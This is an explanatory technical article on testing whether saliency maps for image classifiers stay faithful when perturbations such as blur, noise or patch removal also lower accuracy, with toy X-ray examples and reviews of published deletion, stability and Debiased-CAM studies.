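# Testing whether saliency explanations are faithful when the perturbation also lowers model accuracy

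## What saliency maps claim and how perturbation tests check them

A saliency map, or attribution, explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each feature of the input, such as a pixel in an image or a word in a text, contributed to that output. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture. People who build or audit models for medical imaging and self-driving cars use these maps to check that a model relies on sensible evidence. The maps are useful for this only if they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model actually used. Researchers can't determine this by inspecting a large network directly, so they test maps by perturbation, which means deliberately changing the input and observing how the model's output or the map changes. Changing the input often also makes the model less accurate, in which case a bad test score may come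 from the model, the altered input or the map.

### Class, confidence and accuracy

For an input $x$, a classifier $f$ computes one number per class, the logit $f_c(x)$, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1, $p_c = e^{f_c} / \sum_k e^{f_k}$. The model's confidence on $x$ is the probability of the predicted class. Accuracy is the share of inputs in a set for which the predicted class matches the true label.

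Logits, probabilities and the predicted class don't always change together. If every logit rises by 2, the probabilities stay the same. Confidence can also fall without changing the predicted class. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the probability of the true class drops from 0.9 to 0.6 when the image changes. The prediction is still correct, so accuracy is unchanged, but a system that acts only on predictions with a probability above 0.8 would now reject it.

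Accuracy can also hide changes in the predicted class. Wei and colleagues sort each pair of original and altered images by whether the prediction was right before and after. The fall in accuracy equals the share of harmful flips (right to wrong) minus the share of corrections (wrong to right). If 50 of 1,000 images flip in each direction, accuracy stays the same although 100 predictions have changed. Switches from one wrong class to another add to the number of changed predictions without affecting accuracy. The difference between the change in accuracy and the share of changed predictions can be large in practice. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) compares pairs of models retrained on fresh samples of nine chemistry datasets. The two models' accuracy differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they disagreed on 8 to 22% of individual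 predictions. In that study the model changed and the inputs stayed the same, but the same arithmetic applies.

### How the common methods produce a map

The simplest saliency map is the gradient. For a class $c$, it records the derivative $\partial f_c / \partial x_i$ at each pixel $i$, which measures how strongly the class score would respond to a tiny change in that pixel. The gradient can miss features that matter. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give a model with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though the whole score of 1 is due to $x$.

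Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed instead, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of features, often a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, accumulates the gradients on the way, and multiplies the result by how far each feature has moved:

$$\text{IG}_i = \Delta_i \int_0^1 g_i(t)\, dt, \qquad \Delta_i = x_i - x'_i$$

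Here $g_i(t)$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to feature $i$, taken at the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. With a baseline of 0, the one feature in the flat model above correctly gets a score of 1.

SmoothGrad deals with a different weakness, the speckled look of raw gradient maps. It adds random noise to copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. *SmoothGrad* (2017) recommends around 50 copies and noise of about 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values.

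Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, image models whose layers slide small filters over the picture. It takes the grids of activations from the last such layer, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, sums the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map is coarse, often 7 by 7 cells, so software enlarges it to the size of the image.

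LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It cuts the image into segments, hides random sets of them, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original image. Each segment's coefficient in the linear model is its saliency score.

SHAP scores features with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Features are added one at a time in some order, with reference values standing in for those still missing. A feature's score is the average change in output when it is added, taken over all orders. An exact calculation for $d$ features needs $2^d$ evaluations, so most versions sample or approximate.

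Each of these methods measures something slightly different. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), illustrates this with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0) splits the credit equally, ½ and ½. With baseline (1, 0), it gives all the credit to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ differs from the baseline. Both maps are correct for their baselines. The survey also cites Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

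Every saliency map explains one chosen output. If a photograph contains a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" and the map for "cat" should differ, even though the image and the model are the same. Testers usually explain the predicted class. If a perturbation changes the prediction from "dog" to "cat", code that always explains the top class will mistakenly compare a map for "dog" with a map for "cat". The map also depends on whether the chosen output is a logit or a probability. The probability of "dog" depends on the logits of all the classes, so evidence against "cat" can appear in the map for that probability.

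### Faithful, stable, plausible, correct

Suppose a network sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "healthy". Most of the pneumonia cases in its training data came from one hospital, whose scanner prints a marker in the corner of the film, and the network has learned to rely on that marker. A saliency map that highlights the corner is faithful because it shows what the network uses, but it is not plausible to a radiologist, who knows that nothing in the corner is evidence of pneumonia. A map that highlights the lungs instead would be plausible but unfaithful.

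A saliency map can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong. If the model labels a healthy patient from the same hospital "pneumonia", a map that highlights the marker is a faithful explanation of the wrong answer, and a useful one because it reveals the fault. Stability, the degree to which a map stays the same when the input changes, is also separate from faithfulness. A method that highlighted the middle of every film would be perfectly stable and explain nothing. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026), a benchmark of stability, acknowledges that a method that gives identical but incorrect maps will score well on it.

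Some popular evaluations confuse these properties. One common check measures how much of a map falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Sarpong and Commey point out that a map can match the box perfectly and still be unfaithful if the model used something outside it. A faithful map can also extend outside the box. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a butterfly on a leaf for which Integrated Gradients also highlights the leaf, which may well have helped the network.

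Papers name their metrics inconsistently. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the formulas in the literature and found that what one paper calls robustness another calls stability, or even fidelity, which is elsewhere a synonym for faithfulness. Readers therefore have to check the formula behind a published score before relying on its name.

### Two tests on one X-ray

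A removal test keeps the saliency map fixed and measures how the model responds when parts of the image are removed. Here, we divide the X-ray into four patches: the marker, the left lung, the right lung and the background.

1. Compute a map for "pneumonia" on the intact film and rank the patches by score.
2. Cover the top patch with grey, run the network again and record the probability of "pneumonia", even if the predicted class has changed.
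3. Cover the next patch as well, and go on until nothing is left.
4. Repeat with the patches in random order. This is the random-ranking baseline.

If the map ranks highest the regions the network relies on, the probability should fall early, and faster than when regions are removed at random. For example, suppose the pneumonia logit minus the healthy logit is $-1.2$, plus 3 if the marker is visible, 0.6 if the left lung is visible and 0.4 if the right lung is visible. The background adds 0. One map ranks the marker first, then the left lung, the right lung and the background. Another map ranks both lungs ahead of the marker.

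| Patches covered | Marker ranked first | Lungs ranked first | Average over random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The map that a radiologist would prefer does worse than chance for the first two steps. Testers often also run the procedure in reverse, restoring patches to an empty image, and summarise the two curves as deletion and insertion scores. The toy model avoids an important problem with real networks, which may react to the grey itself instead of treating a grey patch as absent.

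A re-explanation test changes the input without consulting the map, and measures the map.

1. Compute a map for "pneumonia" on the original film.
2. Alter the film in a way fixed in advance. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar use a rotation of 15 degrees, a shift of 20 pixels, a 1.5-fold increase in brightness, random noise and heavy JPEG compression.
3. Run the network on the altered film and compute a new map for the same class.
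4. Compare the two maps with a similarity measure. After a rotation or a shift, the maps no longer line up pixel by pixel unless the tester moves one of them back.

The idea behind this test is that similar inputs should get similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this by searching near each input for the altered version that maximises the change in the map divided by the change in the input. For a photograph of a dog, they found an altered copy that looks the same to a person. A ResNet classified both images as "bull mastiff", with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their gradient maps were very different.

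When the outputs are that close, there is a fairly good case for blaming the saliency method, but equal outputs do not prove that the network reached them in the same way. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether a map should be stable when the model is not, such as when the model gives weight to background noise that matters in one image but not in the next. They answer that it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging the model wants to see the noise, while someone trying to learn about the thing it predicts wants to see only the evidence it uses consistently. The same doubt arises when the model changes and the image does not. *Position* (2026), an argument about medical imaging, discusses classifiers that perform as well after further training as before, while their maps move to other regions. We cannot tell from a single saliency method whether the network or the method is responsible.

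Removal tests therefore provide evidence about faithfulness, while re-explanation tests provide evidence about stability. In both, the tester sees only the combined behaviour of the model, input and saliency method. By 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues had found that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between artefacts of the altered data, faults in the model and faults in the method, so they turned to axioms.

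### Measuring how similar two maps are

Looking at saliency maps is a poor way to compare them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. Three numerical measures are commonly used to compare maps.

Spearman rank correlation compares the order of the features. Rank the $d$ features in each map, let $D_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, and, if there are no ties, compute

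$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i D_i^2}{d(d^2 - 1)}$$

$\rho$ is 1 when the two orders are the same, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose the first map of the X-ray ranks the marker, left lung, right lung and background in that order, and the second swaps the marker and the left lung. Then $\rho$ is still as high as 0.8, even though the top-ranked patch has changed.

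Top-k overlap compares only the $k$ highest-scoring features in each map. Its usual form, the Jaccard index, divides the number of features in both top-k sets by the number in at least one. For the same pair of X-ray maps, it is 0 at $k = 1$ and 1 at $k = 2$, so the result can depend entirely on the choice of $k$. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar set $k$ to 100 out of 150,528 values (224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels), or the top 0.07%.

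Structural similarity, or SSIM, comes from research on image quality and takes account of position. It slides a small window over the two maps, $A$ and $B$, and multiplies a comparison of their local means $m$ by a comparison of their local variances $v$ and covariance $v_{AB}$:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2 m_A m_B + c_1}{m_A^2 + m_B^2 + c_1} \times \frac{2 v_{AB} + c_2}{v_A + v_B + c_2}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (2026) gives the range as 0 to 1, but the formula gives negative values when one map rises where the other falls. Since SSIM needs a spatial layout, *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses it for images and rank correlations for tabular data.

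The measures can disagree about the same maps. These are Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's averages on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for pairs in which the predicted class stayed the same:

| Method | SSIM | Spearman, rescaled to 0–1 | Spearman, original scale | Top-100 Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
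| LIME | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Integrated Gradients is about twice as stable as LIME by SSIM, but slightly less stable by top-100 overlap. The benchmark maps $\rho$ to $(\rho + 1)/2$ before averaging it with the other measures, and its published figures are on that scale. This makes agreement look stronger than it is, since a published figure of 0.60 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only 0.21. The Jaccard figures make agreement look weaker than it is. A value of 0.06 means that the two top-100 sets share about 11 entries, while two random sets would share fewer than one on average.

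Whether testers keep the signs of saliency scores can reverse their conclusion. Many maps give negative scores to features that count against the class, and some testers take absolute values before ranking. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained image network with random ones, layer by layer from the top. When they took absolute values, the Integrated Gradients maps of the randomized network still correlated with the originals, and the outline of the bird in the picture was still visible. When they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

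None of the three measures, as the benchmark computes them, detects a change in a map's overall strength. Ranks and top-k sets depend only on the order of the scores, and SSIM misses the change because the benchmark first rescales each map to run from 0 to 1. If a perturbation halves every score in an Integrated Gradients map, all three measures still give a perfect match, even though, by completeness, the gap between the model's output and its baseline output has also halved.

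## How a drop in accuracy distorts the test

Removal tests and re-explanation tests both evaluate a saliency method by changing an input and recording the result. But the change also affects how the model handles the input, which can raise or lower the method's score regardless of how good the saliency map is. A drop in accuracy is the most visible sign of this problem.

### Two routes to the same result

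In a removal test, covering a patch can lower the class probability in two ways. It removes evidence the network was using, which is what the test should measure. It also adds new content, such as a flat grey square, which makes the input out-of-distribution. The probability may fall for that reason alone, whatever was under the square.

In the invented X-ray network from the previous section, the marker adds 3 to the logit difference in favour of "pneumonia", while the lungs add only 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose that no training image had a flat grey area inside the chest, and that each grey lung lowers the difference by a further 3. Covering the marker still reduces the probability of "pneumonia" from 0.94 to 0.45, but covering the left lung now reduces it to 0.31, although that lung contributed very little to the original prediction. The map that ranks the lungs first therefore scores better than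 both the map that ranks the marker first and random removal, which gives an average of 0.51 after one patch. Yet the map that ranks the lungs first is unfaithful, because the network still relies mainly on the marker when the film is intact. The size of this effect depends on what the tester puts in place of the removed pixels.

In a re-explanation test, a perturbation can change the map by three routes:

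- The perturbation changes the evidence in the image, and the network comes to rely on something else. A faithful map has to change.
- The network relies on the same things as before, but the method is erratic. LIME and SmoothGrad use random samples, so they can give two different maps for the same image. Integrated Gradients multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so brightening a picture can alter the scores even if the gradients stay the same.
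- The predicted class changes, and the software explains the new class instead of the old one.

When blur or noise makes a network rely on different evidence, the network usually makes more mistakes. This shift in evidence also changes the saliency map, but the mistakes themselves don't.

A perfectly faithful method will tend to give less similar maps as accuracy falls. An erratic method may do the same, because stronger perturbations alter more pixels. So if a graph shows accuracy and map similarity falling together, we can't tell from it whether the method is faithful or erratic.

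### How changed predictions enter the average

An invented example shows the effect on a published score. Suppose that a saliency method gives maps with an average similarity of 0.80 when the model's prediction stays the same, and 0.30 when the prediction flips to another class. If a share $q$ of the predictions flip, the overall average is

$$S = 0.80\,(1 - q) + 0.30\,q = 0.80 - 0.50\,q$$

The average is 0.625 for a model whose prediction flips on 35% of the images and 0.775 for one whose prediction flips on 5%. The saliency method behaves identically in both cases, but a reader who sees only the averages would conclude that it is much more stable on the second model.

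Comparing methods on a single model avoids differences in the flip rate, but that rate can still determine which method ranks first. For example, we can compare the method above, A, with an invented method, B, whose similarity is 0.75 when the prediction holds and 0.60 when it flips.

| Share of predictions that flip | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.775 | 0.743 |
| 35% | 0.625 | 0.698 |

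A is more stable than B whenever the prediction stays the same, but B scores better overall once more than about 14% of predictions change. B's advantage comes from the images on which the network changed its answer, where a large change in the map may well be correct.

Accuracy only roughly indicates the flip rate. If accuracy is $a$ before the perturbation and $b$ after it, at least a fraction $|a - b|$ of the predictions must have changed. When $a + b$ is at least 1, the model must have classified at least a fraction $a + b - 1$ of the images correctly both times, so at most $2 - a - b$ of the predictions changed. If accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the flip rate could be between 10% and 30%.

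### A map that never changes

The opposite error is to reward a map for staying the same when it should have changed. Suppose a network predicts "pneumonia" from a marker in the corner of an X-ray. Blur wipes out the marker, and the network still predicts "pneumonia", but now from the lungs. A method that always highlights the corner gets a perfect similarity score, even though its map is wrong for the blurred X-ray. A faithful method would highlight the lungs instead and get a lower score.

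Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, built a metric that penalises this. They measure consistency, $C$, as the average SSIM between maps when the prediction stays the same. They measure sensitivity, $V$, as the average of 1 − SSIM when the prediction changes, either because they altered the image or because they took the network from a different stage of training. The final score is the harmonic mean:

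$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2\,C\,V}{C + V}$$

A map that never changes has $C = 1$ and $V = 0$, so its COSE score is 0. Daroya and colleagues found that high $C$ and high $V$ often conflict. Grad-CAM had the best combined scores, but its maps varied too little on datasets with very similar classes, such as bird species.

The metric still uses the predicted class to decide whether the explanation should change, and this can give the wrong answer. In a two-class problem, a probability that moves from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the prediction, though the network may have used almost the same evidence. Daroya and colleagues also doubt that anyone can justify what the map should do when the altered image is unlike the training data, so they used only alterations that the networks had seen in training, such as flips and moderate changes in contrast. This makes the map's expected behavior easier to defend, but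 it leaves out the damaged images on which accuracy falls most.

### Debiased-CAM and agreement with the clean map

A project on blurred photographs shows how a stability score can acquire the name of faithfulness. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, trained an ordinary convolutional network on clean images and used its Grad-CAM map of each clean image as a reference. They then damaged the images, computed new maps and compared them with the reference by Pearson correlation:

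$$r = \frac{\sum_i (A_i - m_A)(B_i - m_B)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (A_i - m_A)^2 \, \sum_i (B_i - m_B)^2}}$$

Here $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the scores of pixel $i$ in the two maps, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the maps' average scores. The correlation is 1 if one map is a rescaled copy of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues call this score "CAM faithfulness".

In their blur, colour and lighting studies, the score and the network's performance generally fell together:

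- On photographs of ten kinds of object, such as fish, churches and garbage trucks, both fell as the blur increased.
- On pictures from wearable cameras, where the network had to recognise what the wearer was doing, both fell steeply with blur.
- Changing the colour temperature of the wearable-camera pictures did less damage to both than blur. Orange tints did more damage to both than blue ones.
- For outdoor scenes, the researchers blended day and night photographs taken from the same position. Both measures fell as the blend became darker.

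In a further study, on writing captions for photographs, performance was poor and the maps' scores were low even with slight blur.

We would expect this pattern if the maps correctly tracked a network that was losing its evidence. Zhang and colleagues accept that reading, writing that the altered map "represents what the CNN considers important in a biased image". A CNN is a convolutional neural network, and "biased" here means blurred, tinted or darkened. In a photograph of a man with a fish, the map for "fish" moved from the fish to the man as the blur increased. If the network had come to use the man as evidence for "fish", the new map was faithful and the old one would have been wrong for the blurred picture. Under the correlation score, the move counts as a loss of faithfulness either way.

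The reference map causes another problem when the score is used to compare networks, because the map always comes from the ordinary network run on the clean image. For a network retrained on damaged images, the score therefore reflects differences between the two networks as well as between the two images. In the colour study, the retrained network performed about as well as the ordinary one but had a lower score. This could be because its maps were worse or because it had learned to recognise the activities from other parts of the scene, and the score can't distinguish between these causes.

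Zhang and colleagues had a practical reason for wanting agreement with the clean map. They imagined a camera that blurs its pictures to protect privacy, labels them automatically and shows a heatmap so that people can check the label. A heatmap on the man could lead a user to reject the correct label "fish". The researchers therefore trained a network to keep its maps close to the clean ones, by adding a second term to the usual classification loss $L_y$:

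$$L = L_y + \omega L_M$$

$L_M$ is the mean squared difference between the new network's map of the damaged image and the reference map, and $\omega$ is the weight on this difference. In a user study with mildly blurred images, people mislabelled 9.5% of the images when they saw the new network's maps and 18.2% when they saw the ordinary network's. With strong blur, the maps didn't improve people's answers.

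These results are good evidence that agreement with the clean map is useful to people, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, since the training directly rewards the quantity that the score measures. The new network also classified damaged images better, which suggests that it had learned to find the fish through the blur. But someone could also train a network to produce acceptable maps while it still relies on something else. Zhang and colleagues warn about a version of this, in which a developer retrains an unfair model's explanations to make the model look fair. They also say they assumed the clean maps were reliable, and that people should check that assumption.

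The published scores don't separate images whose prediction changed from those whose prediction stayed the same. For the user studies, the researchers chose pictures that the network labelled correctly when they were clear, and showed the map for the correct label even if the network got the blurred version wrong. This avoids comparing a map for "fish" with a map for "dog", but the prediction can still change. In the example with the man and the fish, the ordinary network predicted "dog" at the strongest blur.

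### Corrupted images in later work

*AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025), which treats shifted maps as a fault to repair, describes the same pattern. It reports that noise, blur and bad weather make a network's maps shift or break up, and that these shifts correlate strongly with the loss of accuracy, but it gives no correlation coefficient.

For the maps they used, part of this link is simple arithmetic. They computed class activation maps, or CAMs, the predecessor of Grad-CAM. The CAM for class $c$ adds up the last layer's grids of activations, $A_k$, using the network's own weights $w_k^c$ for that class. Their networks were ResNets, which average each grid before the final step, so the logit is the average of the map over its $n$ cells plus a constant $b_c$:

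$$M_c(i) = \sum_k w_k^c A_k(i), \qquad f_c(x) = b_c + \frac{1}{n} \sum_i M_c(i)$$

If noise lowers the logit for "dog", the average of the "dog" map before any rescaling must fall by the same amount, so that map can't stay the same.

Like the Debiased-CAM team, Zhang, Wang and Zhao trained networks to match the maps that the original network produced on clean images. They alternated this with ordinary training on clean and damaged images, and repaired a separate network for each of 15 kinds of damage. On CIFAR-10-C, a standard collection of small damaged images, the average error score fell from 94.2 to 30.4. Ordinary training without the map-matching step reduced it only to 82.0. If the shifts in the maps had been noise from the saliency method, correcting them should have done little to improve recognition. The result suggests that many of the shifts faithfully reflected a real change in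 the network.

The training procedure compares maps for the top few classes of both the clean and the damaged image, so it always compares two maps for the same class, such as "dog". The paper doesn't give separate results for images whose prediction flipped, and it gives no similarity scores for the maps.

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the robustness of explainable AI in medical image recognition*, excluded changed predictions in only one half of their study. In that half, they searched for tiny alterations that would change the saliency map as much as possible, and accepted an altered image only if the predicted class stayed the same. In the other half, they applied reduced contrast, JPEG compression or speckle noise to all the test images, and reported the average similarity of the maps without separating out the images whose predicted class had changed. The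 following figures are for a ResNet50 on photographs of skin lesions, which had an accuracy of 0.91 on the undamaged images.

| Damage | Accuracy | Grad-CAM, SSIM | SmoothGrad, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Grad-CAM's similarity falls with accuracy, while SmoothGrad's hardly changes. But SmoothGrad's similarity is already low when contrast is reduced, which barely affects accuracy, so this result doesn't show that SmoothGrad is more robust. Its maps may vary so much between runs that damaging the image makes little difference. Running SmoothGrad twice on the same undamaged image would show how much of the variation comes from its own random noise.

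Repetto and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can change a good deal even when predictions are stable. Their search for tiny alterations supports this directly. The figures for reduced contrast support it less well, because accuracy can stay the same while individual predictions change.

Flips explain at most about 0.12 of the 0.21 difference in Grad-CAM's similarity between the two kinds of damage, if the published standard deviation of 0.18 measures the spread across images. The two accuracies imply that between 14% and 32% of the predictions changed under JPEG compression. For flips to explain the whole difference, similarity would have to stay at 0.92 for images that kept their prediction and average 0.26 or less for flipped images, to give the overall average of 0.71. Mixing two groups that far apart would produce a standard deviation of at least 0.30. With a standard deviation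 of 0.18, similarity among the images that kept their prediction can't have averaged more than about 0.83. The rest of the difference comes from these images, on which the network may or may not have used the same evidence.

### The same pattern without a saliency method

A model's accuracy and its explanations can get worse together even when no saliency method is involved. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that first score a picture on a list of named concepts and then compute the class from those scores alone. The concept scores serve as the explanation, but they are also part of the model's computation, so any change in the scores is a change in that computation.

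The researchers damaged photographs in ten ways, at five levels of severity. One of their models, a Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Model, had an accuracy of 0.72 on clean ImageNet photographs. Under Gaussian noise, its results were as follows:

| Severity | Accuracy | Cosine similarity of image encoding | Spearman correlation of concept scores | Images whose top concept changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
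| 1 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 78% |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 96% |

The model computes its concept scores from the image encoding, which is a list of numbers, and cosine similarity is 1 when two such lists point in the same direction. Accuracy and the two similarity measures fall together, as they do in the studies of heatmaps, while the top concept changes in more and more images. These changes reflect what reached the final stage of the model, so it would be a mistake to treat the concept scores as the output of a separate explanation method and call that method unstable.

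Concept scores are only partly comparable to saliency maps, because the final stage multiplies each score by a weight, and the concept with the highest score may not be the one that contributed most to the prediction. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues say they measured the stability of the concept scores, not the faithfulness of the explanations. Their averages also cover all images, whether or not the prediction changed.

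They show how another of their models responded to two damaged versions of one photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo. When they deleted random pixels, the ranking of the concepts changed and the model predicted "American egret". When they added motion blur, the ranking changed about as much, but the new mixture of concepts still favoured the cockatoo. A test that requires the same explanation whenever the predicted class is the same would penalise a correct explanation of the blurred picture.

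## Removing pixels without retraining: baselines and replacement values

Deletion and insertion are the standard removal tests. Most testers run them without retraining the model on altered images. The score then depends on both the saliency map and the values that replace the removed pixels, and a poor replacement can make a good map score no better than a random one.

### Deletion and insertion

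The deletion test is the removal procedure already applied to the X-ray: replace the patches in the order the map ranks them, a fixed share at a time, and record the probability of the explained class after each step. Its score is the area under the curve of these probabilities. With $K$ equal steps, and with $p_k$ for the probability after step $k$, the area is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p_{k-1} + p_k}{2}$$

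A low deletion area is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a high area is good. If the empty image consists of the same replacement values used for deletion, insertion produces the same images as deleting the lowest-ranked patches first, in reverse order. In that case, results reported as "least relevant first" and as "insertion" measure the same thing.

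### What random order scores

The area under a single curve means little, because replacing any part of an image can lower the probability. The table gives the areas for the invented X-ray network, which relies mainly on the marker. It compares neutral grey patches with grey patches that cause an extra drop in probability when they cover the lungs.

| Order of removal | Deletion area, neutral grey | Deletion area, damaging grey |
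|---|---|---|
| Marker first | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Lungs first | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Average over random orders | 0.61 | 0.30 |

When the grey does damage, random removal achieves an area of 0.30, which looks better than an area of 0.39. A tester therefore has to compare each map with random order, using the same replacement and removing the same amount. The marker-first map's advantage over random order shrinks from 0.22 to 0.06 between the columns, even though the map and the network's original evidence are the same.

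The random-order baseline doesn't fully correct for the damage done by grey replacement. It measures the average damage over all positions, but grey does more damage on the lungs than elsewhere, so the unfaithful lungs-first map still gets the better score.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends a second reference, an order found by searching for the best possible score. This shows how far a score can rise above that of random order. But $n$ patches have $n!$ possible orders, so testers usually have to approximate the search, and it will favor orders that score better because of damage from the replacement.

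### The breast MRI study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen showed how much the replacement can matter on real scans. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each of one breast, labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, on 792 samples and kept 116 for testing. Its test accuracy was 0.57.

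They removed patches in steps of 5% and compared four kinds of removal. Because they had rescaled the scans to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they could set "black" to −10 and "white" to 10, both outside the range of the test scans. They also tried the lowest intensity in each scan, and attention masking, which hides patches inside the transformer. These are the deletion areas for random order and four of the saliency methods:

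| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Random minus best | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.153 | 0.176 |

The maps are the same in every column. With black patches, the best method beats random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. All four methods are clearly better than random with attention masking, and the best ones beat it by 0.176.

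The black scores all lie just above 1/3, about what we would expect if the network gave nearly the same answer to every scan with black patches. Each score is an average over the three classes, whose probabilities add up to 1, so any constant answer would average exactly 1/3. If a few black patches are enough to cause this, the order in which the rest are blacked out can hardly affect the area.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on what replaces the removed pixels. The loss of separation between methods is better evidence for this than the change in which method ranks first. Gradient Attention Rollout ranks first with black patches and Grad-CAM with white ones, but the two never differ by more than 0.010, and their confidence intervals overlap in every column.

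The researchers defend testing explanations on a model with an accuracy of only 0.57. They argue that an explanation method should reflect how the model decides, however well it predicts, because faithfulness concerns the learned model and not the medical task. This is correct by the definition of faithfulness.

A weak model can still make the test less sensitive. If a three-class model starts with a probability of 0.45, that probability can fall only about 0.12 before it reaches one third, so good and bad maps get similar areas. In this study, the attention-masking results show that the test had enough room to separate the methods. The model's weakness also can't explain the poor separation with black patches, because the same model produced every column. The researchers acknowledge that the methods might rank differently on a better model.

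They also found that much of Grad-CAM's advantage came from explaining a particular class. When they averaged its maps over the three classes, its deletion area with attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for random order. Some transformer methods use only attention weights and give one map for all classes, so comparing them directly with ordinary Grad-CAM is unfair.

### Hiding patches inside a transformer

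A transformer turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. In each layer, every token takes in information from the others through a weighted average. If $s_{ij}$ is the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $S$ is the set of patches the tester has kept, the weights under attention masking are

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{s_{ik}}} \quad \text{for } j \in S, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

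The hidden patches contribute nothing and the remaining weights still add up to 1, so no replacement colour is needed. A convolutional network can't do this, because its filters slide over the whole picture and need a value at every pixel.

An earlier experiment by Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed the benefit. They blacked out patches for a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and dropped the corresponding tokens from a vision transformer. As more patches went black, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image black, most of the ResNet's predictions had little to do with the image's content. The transformer usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related class.

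They then tested four rankings of patches on each network: the network's own LIME map, the LIME map of an identical network trained from a different random start, the LIME map of the other architecture, and a random order. On the ResNet, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, its own map changed them fastest, followed by the map from the other transformer, while the ResNet's map and the random order had little effect. Borrowed maps are a useful addition to random order because they have the shape of a real saliency map. If one method highlights a compact region and random order scatters patches, the two may do different amounts of damage for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A map made for another image would serve the same purpose as a borrowed one.

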